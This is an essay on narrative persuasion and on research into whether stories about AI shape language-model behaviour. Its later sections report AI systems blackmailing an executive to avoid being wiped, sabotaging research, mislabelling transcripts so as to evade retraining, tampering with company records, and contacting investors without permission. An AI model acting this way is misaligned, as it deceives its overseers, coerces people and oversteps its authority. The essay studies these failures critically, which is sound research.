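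Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers argue less. Someone told that shopping malls are dangerous may ask how many people die in them each year, but a reader frightened for the little girl probably won't. In another of their experiments, the most absorbed readers noticed the fewest parts of the story that seemed false. Green and Appel's *Narrative Transportation* (2024) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which people resisted stories less than other messages, even when the story was obviously meant to persuade them.

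Readers may also *identify* with a character, temporarily adopting that character's viewpoint and goals. Green and Appel describe an Israeli experiment with a story about two people who disagree over campus demonstrations. Readers who identified with the character they already agreed with became more extreme in their views, while those who identified with the other character became more moderate. A novelist who writes a sympathetic AI developer and an equally sympathetic critic can't control which of these happens.

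### The average effect

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio drama. In 63 of them, the comparison group got no message or an unrelated one. The average effect was 0.236 standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the share of the audience that scores above the comparison group's average is

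Φ(0.236) ≈ 0.59

where Φ is the proportion of a bell curve lying below a given point. So if the comparison group split evenly over a proposed law, about 59 in every 100 people who saw the film would favour it. That is a worthwhile effect for a campaigner, but 41 people would still be against the law.

The result also depends on where the experiment takes place. The table converts the averages in the same way:

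| Setting | Average effect | In favour, out of 100 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.322 | 63 | 57 to 68 |
| Online | 0.276 | 61 | 49 to 72 |
| Field | 0.112 | 54 | 47 to 62 |

Field experiments come closest to ordinary viewing. Their average effect is about a third of the average in laboratory experiments, and the true effect could be zero.

Rahmani and colleagues left out printed stories, so their figures don't cover novels. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, report a correlation of *r* = 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that match it. For two groups of equal size, that converts to

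2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) = 0.34/0.985 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations

Braddock and Dillard found a higher correlation for behaviour, 0.23, but from only five studies. In *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, Shen, Sheer and Li (2015) found a much smaller average effect, about 0.13 standard deviations, and no significant effect for print narratives.

These figures mostly come from comparing people who received a story with people who received no relevant message, but someone with a case to make usually wants to know whether a story would persuade better than a pamphlet. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, compared stories with non-narrative messages in 14 studies, nearly all about health. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations at first and by 0.16 at follow-ups an average of two months later. Print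 did at least as well as audio and video, which conflicts with Shen and colleagues' finding. For fictional stories alone, the advantage was only 0.07 at first and 0.08 later, and neither figure was clearly above zero. Rahmani and colleagues found no reliable difference between stories and other messages in 14 comparisons of their own.

Transportation explained little of the advantage that Oschatz and Marker did find. In their model, telling the message as a story raised transportation by 0.21, and each unit of transportation raised agreement by 0.05. This route therefore contributed

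0.21 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01

compared with 0.13 from everything else. Few of the studies had measured transportation, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that absorption is at most part of the explanation.

Rahmani and colleagues think the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them, including people who would avoid a lecture. This is plausible, but people also choose which stories to watch or read. In *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026) asked people about their attitude to refugees and then let them pick a text about migration. In one of the two experiments (548 participants), the preference for texts that confirmed their views was stronger for stories than for expository writing. A novel about the dangers of AI may likewise sell mostly to people who already worry about them.

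### Killer robots and helpful ones

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether science fiction turns people against autonomous weapons. They describe the experiment on the website Good Authority, replying to Ed Finn's complaint in the New York Times about the influence of "killer robot" stories. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half were asked before the questions about weapons, so that the films would be on their minds, and half were asked afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference.

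Neither the reminder nor the label changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had received the reminder first. The effect of the reminder is better evidence than the difference between fans and others, because Young and Carpenter controlled who got the reminder, whereas people choose their own films. But the effect appeared only among the keenest viewers, and an effect confined to a small part of a sample is more likely to be due to chance.

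Participants were reminded of films but didn't watch any, so the experiment measured only the effect of the reminder. The comparison group had also grown up with the Terminator. If forty years of films about killer robots had made all Americans more suspicious of such weapons, both halves of the sample would have been equally suspicious, and the experiment would not have detected the effect.

The wording of a survey question can also change opinions about autonomous weapons. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), by a researcher who debated survey methods with Carpenter, reports that support rises when the question presents the weapons as more necessary. A small shift in opinion after a film may therefore not reflect a settled view.

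For *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel had 75 people meet Telenoid, a small android with a humanlike face and stumps for arms. Beforehand, some read a short story about robots, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. OnFiction (2015) reports that those who read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others did.

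This is a small experiment. With three equal groups of 25, the smallest effect that a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations

That is more than three times the average effect in the meta-analysis by Rahmani and colleagues. Experiments this small often overestimate the effects they detect, because a smaller estimate would not have reached statistical significance.

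In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students the whole of *Robot and Frank*, a film about an ageing jewel thief with failing memory who befriends his service robot. Another 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comparable film about a man who says he has built a time machine. Those who saw *Robot and Frank* reported a clearer idea of service robots than the other group, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost the same two weeks later. Their willingness to use such a robot was 0.16 points higher than the other group's immediately after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

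Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to find them more compatible with their own principles, and students who found them more compatible were more willing to use one. But the experimenters assigned only the film at random, so the links between these measures are correlations. Students who already liked robots may have scored higher on all of them.

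The result for clarity is firmer, but a clear idea can still be inaccurate. One question was whether students could name chores that robots might do for old people, and the film had just shown a robot doing them. A film about a robot that nobody could build might have raised the scores just as much. Appel and colleagues also point out that a film in which the technology is dangerous could have had the opposite effect on acceptance. An experiment that randomly assigned people to a friendly robot, a murderous one or no robot would test more directly what many people fear about science fiction.

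### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Critics often say that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments used news headlines, some presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, some describing its present effects on society and some emphasising its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi call these "narratives" in the broad sense of ways of interpreting AI, but the headlines had no characters or plot, so the results provide very little evidence about novels or films.

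The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes this to show that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". That seems right about what individuals say they worry about. But a survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a parliament that spends a month on one bill has less time for another. Hoes herself was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

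People who accept a warning may still do nothing about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more readily. This is compatible with the Zurich result, because someone can say in a survey that AI might end the world and still not write to a politician.

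### A month later

Climate fiction has provided a better test of how long a story's effect lasts. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson and colleagues ran the first experiment on reading climate fiction, according to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*. They randomly assigned people to read one of two very different climate stories or, for comparison, a story by David Foster Wallace. One of the climate stories, Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", is set in a dystopian future.

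Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?* reports that readers of both climate stories became more concerned that climate change would harm them and future generations. They also rated it as a higher priority and expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. These effects were small to medium, and none was still statistically significant when the researchers tested the same people a month later. The researchers could have missed a small lasting effect, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes a short story will still be influencing readers when a bill comes to a vote.

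In Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction*, Schneider-Mayerson said that countless critics and authors had proclaimed that climate stories would help solve climate change, and that this is an empirical claim. The same could be said of stories about AI.

In other experiments, the effects lasted longer. Across the studies that Rahmani and colleagues pooled, the average effect was 0.268 when researchers measured opinions immediately and 0.199 when they measured them after a delay. The two averages come from different experiments, so the small gap between them doesn't show how much effects fade. When researchers measured opinions both early and late in the same experiment, the effect nearly always shrank, though in some cases part of it lasted more than a year.

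In an experiment reported in Neuroscience News' *Listening Builds Trust, But Stories Change Minds*, professional canvassers talked to 1,485 Americans by video for about ten minutes. Some canvassers told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, and its effect on prejudice and policy opinions lasted at least five weeks. Perhaps it lasted because listeners had to respond to another person, whereas readers of the climate stories were not asked what they thought until they received the questionnaire.

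### Does fiction make people empathetic?

Nussbaum's case for novels depends partly on the idea that practice in reading them makes people better at noticing what others feel. In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano seemed to find evidence for this. Their participants read a few pages of literary fiction, popular fiction or non-fiction, or read nothing. In the best-known test, they then looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words described each person's state of mind. Those who had read literary fiction did slightly better, by about two photographs in the first experiment.

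The result didn't hold up well. In 2016 Maria Eugenia Panero and colleagues combined three research groups' attempts to repeat it, with 792 participants in total, and found no advantage for literary fiction. Kidd and Castano objected that some participants had barely read the texts. In 2018 a large project repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*, and Kidd and Castano's was one of the eight whose results it failed to reproduce.

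Wimmer's later meta-analysis, *Cognitive effects of reading fiction*, combined 368 results from 69 studies and found an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations. The abilities that improved included empathy and *mentalizing*, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. The benefit was smaller when the comparison group read non-fiction than when it read nothing, so part of it may come from reading in general.

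An effect of 0.14 means that the average reader of fiction would score above about 56% of the comparison group. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an experiment needs roughly

2 × (2.8/0.14)² = 800 people in each group

Kidd and Castano's first experiment had fewer than a hundred participants, far too few to measure a small effect. The replications were also too small to rule one out. The best interpretation of the evidence is that fiction probably helps people understand others' thoughts and feelings a little on average, but that reading a few pages won't noticeably change anyone.

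Even a large effect would not answer Posner's objection, because a person can recognise distress in somebody's eyes and exploit it. People who design manipulative chatbots presumably need to understand feelings quite well.

### From participants to officials

The conditions in these experiments are very different from those in which a novel might change a law. A participant may spend ten minutes on an assigned story, while a novel's reader has usually chosen it and spends many hours on it. The longer exposure could make the novel's effect larger. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that longer messages changed behaviour more than short ones. But readers also encounter far more competing information in ordinary life, which may be one reason effects are smaller in the field.

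The effects of repeated exposure are even harder to test. Researchers studying *cultivation*, the gradual effect of seeing the same ideas in many programmes, have found that heavy television viewers tend to overestimate how common violence is. Watching many films about rebellious computers could similarly lead people to overestimate how likely computers are to rebel. But much of the evidence on cultivation compares people who chose how much to watch, and experimenters cannot randomly assign people to grow up without science fiction.

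Paid participants and students also differ from officials. A minister who watches a film about AI will hear from companies, civil servants and rivals before deciding anything, and some of them will raise counter-arguments that an absorbed viewer didn't think of. Officials also have more to lose by changing their minds. But a story could have a large political effect by influencing just one minister, even if its average effect is tiny.

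Even a widely watched film may change national opinion only slightly. Suppose a third of a country watches a film, and support for a law among those viewers rises from 50% to 54%, as the field experiments would suggest. National support then rises by about 1.3 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would probably miss the change.

Most of the experiments also measured what people said rather than what they did. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.21 on behaviour, but the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 0.41. Many of the campaigns in their sample were about health, and persuading someone to get a vaccination is quite different from persuading a legislator to regulate an industry that employs their voters.

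The experiments may also have measured the wrong thing. When Reagan asked General Vessey about *WarGames*, the film had changed what he was paying attention to, which isn't the same as changing his opinion. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies that measured how important people considered an issue. The average effect was 0.163, but the confidence interval ran from −0.129 to 0.455. Stories may influence policy mainly by getting someone to ask a question, and researchers have hardly begun to test that possibility.

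### If false stories work too

An ethical objection is that a storyteller can use the same methods to spread falsehoods. Green and Brock's students responded similarly whether they thought the murder was real or invented. Green and Appel describe an experiment in which readers learned afterwards that a story was false, in some cases because its author had meant to deceive them. Readers who learned of the deception thought badly of the author, but their opinions had still shifted towards the story. In another experiment, a story contained factual errors, such as a character's statement that St Petersburg was the capital of Russia. Some readers repeated such errors in a later quiz, despite a warning that the text might contain mistakes.

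Another finding strengthens the objection. According to Green and Appel, Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker found that stories make people think less carefully about arguments. A story may therefore help someone with weak arguments, while someone with strong arguments may do better to state them plainly. A campaigner with good evidence about a dangerous AI system should probably start with it.

Other kinds of writing mislead people too. When Lisa Fazio and colleagues put false statements in stories and in lists, readers gave more wrong answers after the lists than after the stories. Stories are at most slightly more persuasive than other messages, so giving them up wouldn't protect people from propaganda. A problem more particular to fiction is that novelists aren't expected to publish corrections.

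Defenders of fiction could reply that readers can learn to examine stories. Green and Brock's task with the difficult words shows that reading differently can weaken a story's influence. But a reader looking for difficult words isn't checking whether the story is true, and the task would presumably weaken a true story's influence as much as a false one's.

*From Storytelling and Narrative Persuasion to Storylistening and Narrative Evidence* (Dillon, Craig and Tasker, 2026) offers a better reply by distinguishing telling stories to persuade people from listening to stories to inform a decision. An official who receives an expert's analysis of several conflicting stories is less likely to be swayed by one of them than an official who has just watched a film. But this protects the official only if the stories don't sway the experts, and the quiz experiment suggests that knowing about the danger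 isn't enough to prevent it.

Researchers could test the experts by planting true and false claims in stories and giving the stories to readers with and without literary training. Suppose the untrained readers believe 60% of each kind of claim. If the trained readers believe 40% of each, their training has only made them more suspicious. If they believe 55% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, their training has made them better at telling the two apart, which would be useful to a government.

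## Experiments on language models trained on stories about AI

Experimenters can train one copy of a language model without science fiction and another with extra stories about treacherous computers, then compare how the two behave. If such stories change a model's behavior, the comparison should show it. Experimenters can't do the same with people, because they can't assign anyone to grow up without science fiction.

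### From the page to the model

*Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AIs behaving badly. The AI researcher Alex Turner set it out in a 2025 essay. The proposed route has four steps:

1. The text used for pretraining contains a great deal about AI, including novels, film summaries, news and research papers on how AI might go wrong.
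2. A model that learns to predict this text also learns what an AI character usually does next.
3. Post-training mostly covers the kinds of situation that the developers thought to include.
4. In a situation unlike those, the model falls back on what its pretraining text suggests "an AI assistant" would do.

Under this hypothesis, the model only has to continue a text in the most likely way and doesn't need any wish to survive. The hypothesis also applies to nonfiction, because a research paper warning that AIs may deceive their makers creates much the same expectation as a novel about an AI that does.

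### One model with four reading lists

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained small language models, with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each, on about 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The models differed in what they read about AI:

- One had ordinary web text.
- One had the same text after a filter had removed nearly everything about AI, from technical discussion to HAL 9000. The filter caught about 9% of the pretraining data.
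- One had ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which AIs do the wrong thing.
- One had ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents in which AIs do the right thing.

The test consisted of 4,174 multiple-choice questions, which a Claude model wrote from books, articles and podcasts on AI safety. Each question describes an AI in a difficult situation and offers a good action and a bad one. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The bad action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown.

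Tice and colleagues had generated thousands of documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For the last column, every model had the same post-training and was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Reading about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions, after post-training |
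|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad-AI text added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Good-AI text added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions they hadn't covered. The bad documents made the model slightly worse on the matching questions and no worse on the others. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed favourable and technical accounts as well as portrayals of AI as a villain, so the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't show that those portrayals were the cause.

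The last column shows that, surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AIs made fewer bad choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of misbehaviour may be easier to train out of it. But this happened only when the bad documents were spread through all of pretraining. When the researchers put a smaller quantity into the last 1% of pretraining, the model made bad choices 74% of the time before post-training and 43% afterwards, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

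The main experiment behind these figures didn't separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing. The added documents included science fiction passages and film plot summaries, but also research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. Tice and colleagues also tested fiction by itself, with disappointing results. They rewrote out-of-copyright novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a happy, steadfast AI companion, and added hundreds of millions of tokens of the rewritten novels late in training. The short documents about specific dilemmas worked far better, although they contained less text.

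One possible reason is that most of a novel isn't about how its AI behaves. Nussbaum values novels for this abundance of particular detail, but a small model may learn little about AI from several pages about a raft. Another possible reason is that the companions never faced anything like the dilemmas in the test. Either way, novelists had less influence over the models in this experiment than the headline figures suggest.

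The multiple-choice format also limits what the results show, because a model can pick the approved answer from two options and still act differently when given a task with a deadline and access to email. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for a realistic test of that kind. They also trained only one model on each mixture, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

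### The same documents in a stronger model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI then tried the documents on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, its small reasoning model from 2025. Between pretraining and post-training, it trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good AIs, one on the same number about bad AIs, and one on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the differences between them.

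On the multiple-choice questions from the original study, the copies scored in the expected order, though closer together. In conversation, that order mostly disappeared. Both copies trained on extra documents did at least as well as the one that wasn't, and the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did best on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. When the copies worked as agents on tasks that gave them chances to cheat, the three averages were indistinguishable.

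This result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that a model imitates the AIs it has read about, since documents about bad AIs should then have made it worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made questions of good and bad conduct more prominent for the model. Similarly, someone who has read a dozen accounts of embezzlement might recognise it more quickly at work without being more likely to commit it.

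The one relevant exception was a test that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone. The copy trained on stories about good AIs did better on it than the copy trained on stories about bad ones. This test also had the most conventional plot.

### A story with the ending left out

Anthropic's blackmail test places the model in a fictional company and gives it access to the staff's emails. The emails show that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. In one version, a colleague called David has already argued against the wipe and lost. The test examines whether the model responds by blackmailing Kyle.

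The scenario has a protagonist with a goal, an antagonist with a secret, and a deadline. Kyle's affair has no business relevance and is useful only as leverage. Anton Chekhov advised writers not to hang a gun on the wall unless somebody was going to fire it, and a model trained on many stories could reasonably infer that the affair is there to be used. A real office would have offered more options, and Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' own acknowledgement that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

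The Anthropic researcher whom Willison quotes wanted results that policymakers would find visceral. But the details that make a test memorable can also make it a worse measurement, because nobody can tell from the dramatic version alone how much the behaviour depends on the drama. Running the same test with a duller secret, or with several secrets and no deadline, would help.

Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and models from other companies did too. A company that gives a model access to its email can't be sure the model won't find evidence of an employee's affair.

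### What Anthropic tried

Kutasov and colleagues tried to explain and remove this behaviour. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have come from pretraining and survived post-training. They put a smaller model through a reduced version of the post-training, and its misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. Training that rewarded blackmail should have increased the misbehaviour, so they favour the second explanation. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the test gave the model tools and a job.

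The researchers think the model took the test for "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acted like the AIs in such stories. Some of their evidence comes from a related scenario in which the AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged the research considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Post-training had apparently led the model to associate good behaviour with a character called Claude, so it behaved worse under other names. But it still sabotaged the research quite often under its own name, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

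If the model was drawing on stories, training it on better ones might help. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. They then used the stories for *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. The stories didn't include blackmail or any other situation from the tests. After training on 14 million tokens of them, the rate of sabotage of the cancer research fell from over 65% to around 45%, according to IFLScience.

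A later set of about 12,000 stories, averaging roughly 2,500 tokens each, concentrated on the AI character's inner life. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, with the narrator explaining how the AI set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm, and giving reasons for its actions that a transcript of good behaviour might leave out. Adding the stories to other documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. In the best result with this approach, training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

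Kutasov and colleagues also tried training with no stories in it. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests. This did surprisingly little until they rewrote the responses so that the AI discussed its values. They then tried what they call "difficult advice": conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The table compares the approaches:

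| Training text | Amount | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about good AIs | 14 million tokens | Research sabotage | Over 65% | Around 45% |
| Constitutional documents with stories | A larger set | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| The same, with discussion of values | About 30 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | About 3% |
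| Difficult advice | 3 million tokens | Average of three tests | 22% | About 1% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models had different prior training and the tests differ. But training on difficult advice worked at least as well as anything involving stories, with a tenth as much text as the 12,000 stories alone. It also improved the model's behaviour in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution.

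Plain documents can work too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced this kind of misbehaviour by training on documents that discuss a model's written specification. A study summarised by the University of Oxford also found less blackmail after training on constitutional text, although some other benefits faded when the model was under pressure. The successful methods all seem to explain why an action is right. Stories can do this, but it isn't clear that they are the most efficient way.

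The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through further training in Anthropic's experiments, but that training was also meant to make the model less harmful. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested further training that worked against the earlier training. They first trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about imaginary shipping dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter instead of maximising profit. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the ship that best fit the charter was also the most profitable. When the model later had to choose between following the charter and maximising profit, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

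The researchers then replaced 164 of those decisions, or 2%, with examples that favoured profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who trains a model on stories about noble behaviour and then rewards it for cutting corners can't rely on the stories to prevent that behaviour, or on the model's own account of its values to reveal it.

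### The cure and the cause

In May 2026 Anthropic said on social media that it believed the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". It was more cautious in the technical post, where it wrote that the model had "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Ars Technica and others reported this as a case against dystopian writers.

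Anthropic's experiments don't show that stories about badly behaved AIs caused the models' bad behaviour, only that adding stories about a conscientious AI to the training reduces it. Just as paracetamol lowers a fever whatever the infection, thousands of such stories might reduce blackmail whatever its source.

A rough calculation shows how little the result can settle. Suppose there are three possible causes, equally likely at the start: stories about evil AIs, stories about human blackmailers, and something in post-training. Suppose good stories would reduce blackmail with a probability of 90% if the first is right, 80% if the second is and 70% if the third is. Once the stories have worked, the probability of the first cause is

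0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.38

That is only slightly more than the one-third it started with. All the explanations predict this result, so it gives little reason to prefer one over another.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* makes this objection at length. *Hyperstition* here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about. The author agrees that models pick up behaviour from characters in their training text, but thinks Anthropic had no good evidence for blaming evil AIs in particular. The author suggests that the model might have been playing a disgruntled employee, since people blackmail each other in much fiction and journalism, or that training on difficult tasks might have given it a weak tendency to seek power.

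Some readers defended Anthropic in the comments. One argued that the success of the stories does count as evidence, because it shows that expectations from pretraining still affect the finished model. This seems right, and the test on the smaller model also supports it. But this evidence doesn't single out fiction about AI, because pretraining text includes accounts of human blackmailers as well as stories about AIs like HAL. The same commenter suspected that the contrived plot had also contributed.

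A better test would compare copies of one model that differ only in their pretraining text. Researchers could remove AI villains from the first copy's text, human blackmailers from the second's and both from the third's, then give all three the same post-training and the same blackmail scenario. This would be expensive because the models would have to be capable enough to carry out the blackmail. Until someone runs such a test, science fiction remains only a suspected cause of the behavior.

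The critic also worries about who gets the blame. If stories about evil AI made models dangerous, a company that knew this and trained on them anyway would be responsible. Most of the writers had no idea that anyone would use their work this way. The explanation is also convenient for an AI company, since it partly blames the danger on people who warn about the technology. These concerns are a good reason to ask for stronger evidence than a successful remedy, though they don't make the hypothesis false.

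The critic also argues in the post that a future AI able to plan far better than people wouldn't need novels to learn that power is useful, just as a model that cheats on a programming test can work out that editing the test will produce a pass. Experiments on current models can't settle this. If the critic is right, better training texts might improve today's assistants but do little for the future systems that worry people most.

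### Learning from human characters

There is now direct evidence that stories with no AI in them can change how an assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 very short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting and the adviser responds with subtly harmful advice. The trained model never gave harmful advice to polite users, but did so in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it. Without those 100 stories, the figure was about 1%.

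Stories can change a model's behaviour without showing that behaviour. In another experiment, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narrator described body language that hinted the characters disliked the work. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, a model trained on these stories chose the spreadsheet 16% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model trained on neutral versions and 66% for one trained on stories whose characters enjoyed spreadsheets. No character stated a preference, so the model must have picked it up from the narration. This supports Anthropic's idea that a model can learn something from a narrator that the dialogue leaves out.

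It gives less support to Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail. If a model can learn retaliation from people in ordinary settings, it doesn't need examples of AI villains to learn it.

The trained assistant picked up habits from some characters more than others. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. It also learned more from characters with Yale sweatshirts or Stanford mugs than from otherwise identical characters with merchandise from less famous universities, which suggests that it associated being an assistant with prestigious universities.

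If this effect extends to fiction about AI, developers should worry most about polite villains, because they most resemble chatbots. HAL 9000, which is courteous, articulate and eager to help until it starts killing the crew, would be a greater concern than the Terminator, which has very little in common with a chatbot. This is a guess, because the experiments used thousands of nearly plotless stories that repeated one habit, and no film repeats a single habit so consistently.

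### Failures without a familiar plot

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has avoided blackmail in the original test. The test was famous by then, so later models' training data may have included descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem in their experiments by using models whose pretraining predated the test's publication. A perfect score from a newer model is harder to interpret, and it is little evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

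In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misalignment. In one experiment, a model had to label transcripts according to whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI in the transcripts had refused, on moral grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The model was also told that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage such behaviour in future models.

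Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. On the same transcripts, it did so 17% of the time when the instructions said that the *other* label would be used to discourage behaviour. In its reasoning, the model sometimes wrote that the AI had refused, then labelled it compliant to protect the refusal. A stricter definition of the labels cut the errors to 7%, largely because the model then declined to give a label.

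In another simulation, the founder of a failing company asks an AI agent to tidy its accounts by deleting a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 instead used the founder's laptop to warn his investors without permission.

The usual story about a rebellious computer would not lead us to expect any of this. The closer parallels are familiar human characters, such as the clerk who falsifies a form for a good cause and the obliging bookkeeper. The false labels also look a little like the behaviour of an admirable AI in a story, which defies a bad order to protect the innocent. Nobody has tested whether such stories contribute to the problem, and somebody probably should before developers train on many more of them.

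These rates need some caution because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and ran most of them only 20 times per model. A result of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 43% to 82%. The labelling transcripts also involved causes that Claude models seem to care about, so they don't show that Claude is a less honest judge than its competitors. But the cases show that a developer can't find every failure by going through the plots of famous films.

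### Should writers stop warning people?

A novelist who wants legislators to take deceptive AI seriously has to portray one convincingly, and the novel may later become training text. If self-fulfilling misalignment is real, the novel then slightly increases the danger it warns about. But if the novelist stays silent, people who could reduce the danger may not hear of it.

The amounts of text involved make this dilemma less severe. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about bad AIs. A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so they added the equivalent of

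5,500,000,000 / 130,000 ≈ 42,000 novels

All that raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on questions the documents had been written to match, and had no effect on the others. One more gloomy novel is therefore unlikely to make a measurable difference. A very famous story might, because people keep reviewing, summarising and arguing about it for decades, but its author has little control over that.

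The experiments also suggest that removing bad examples is a poor substitute for adding good ones. Tice and colleagues note that many of their good documents show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it. Removing every document that mentions a wrong action would therefore remove these good examples too.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, got a similar result without using stories. They kept the harmful documents in the pretraining text and inserted short first-person comments that judged the contents by a set of written principles. They also added comments to some harmless documents, so that about 10% of all documents had a comment. The resulting models followed the principles better and were harder to trick into helping with harmful requests than models trained on filtered text. The benefit depended on post-training that matched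 the comments.

A developer can therefore keep *2001: A Space Odyssey* in the training text and add other text alongside it. This is much easier than asking every writer in the world to write encouragingly about AI, and the work falls to the companies that choose the text. The LessWrong critic would weakly favour removing the most psychotic fictional AIs, but not removing the arguments about why a real AI might seek power. A model could in any case learn about the strong overpowering the weak from accounts of the Spanish conquest of the Americas.

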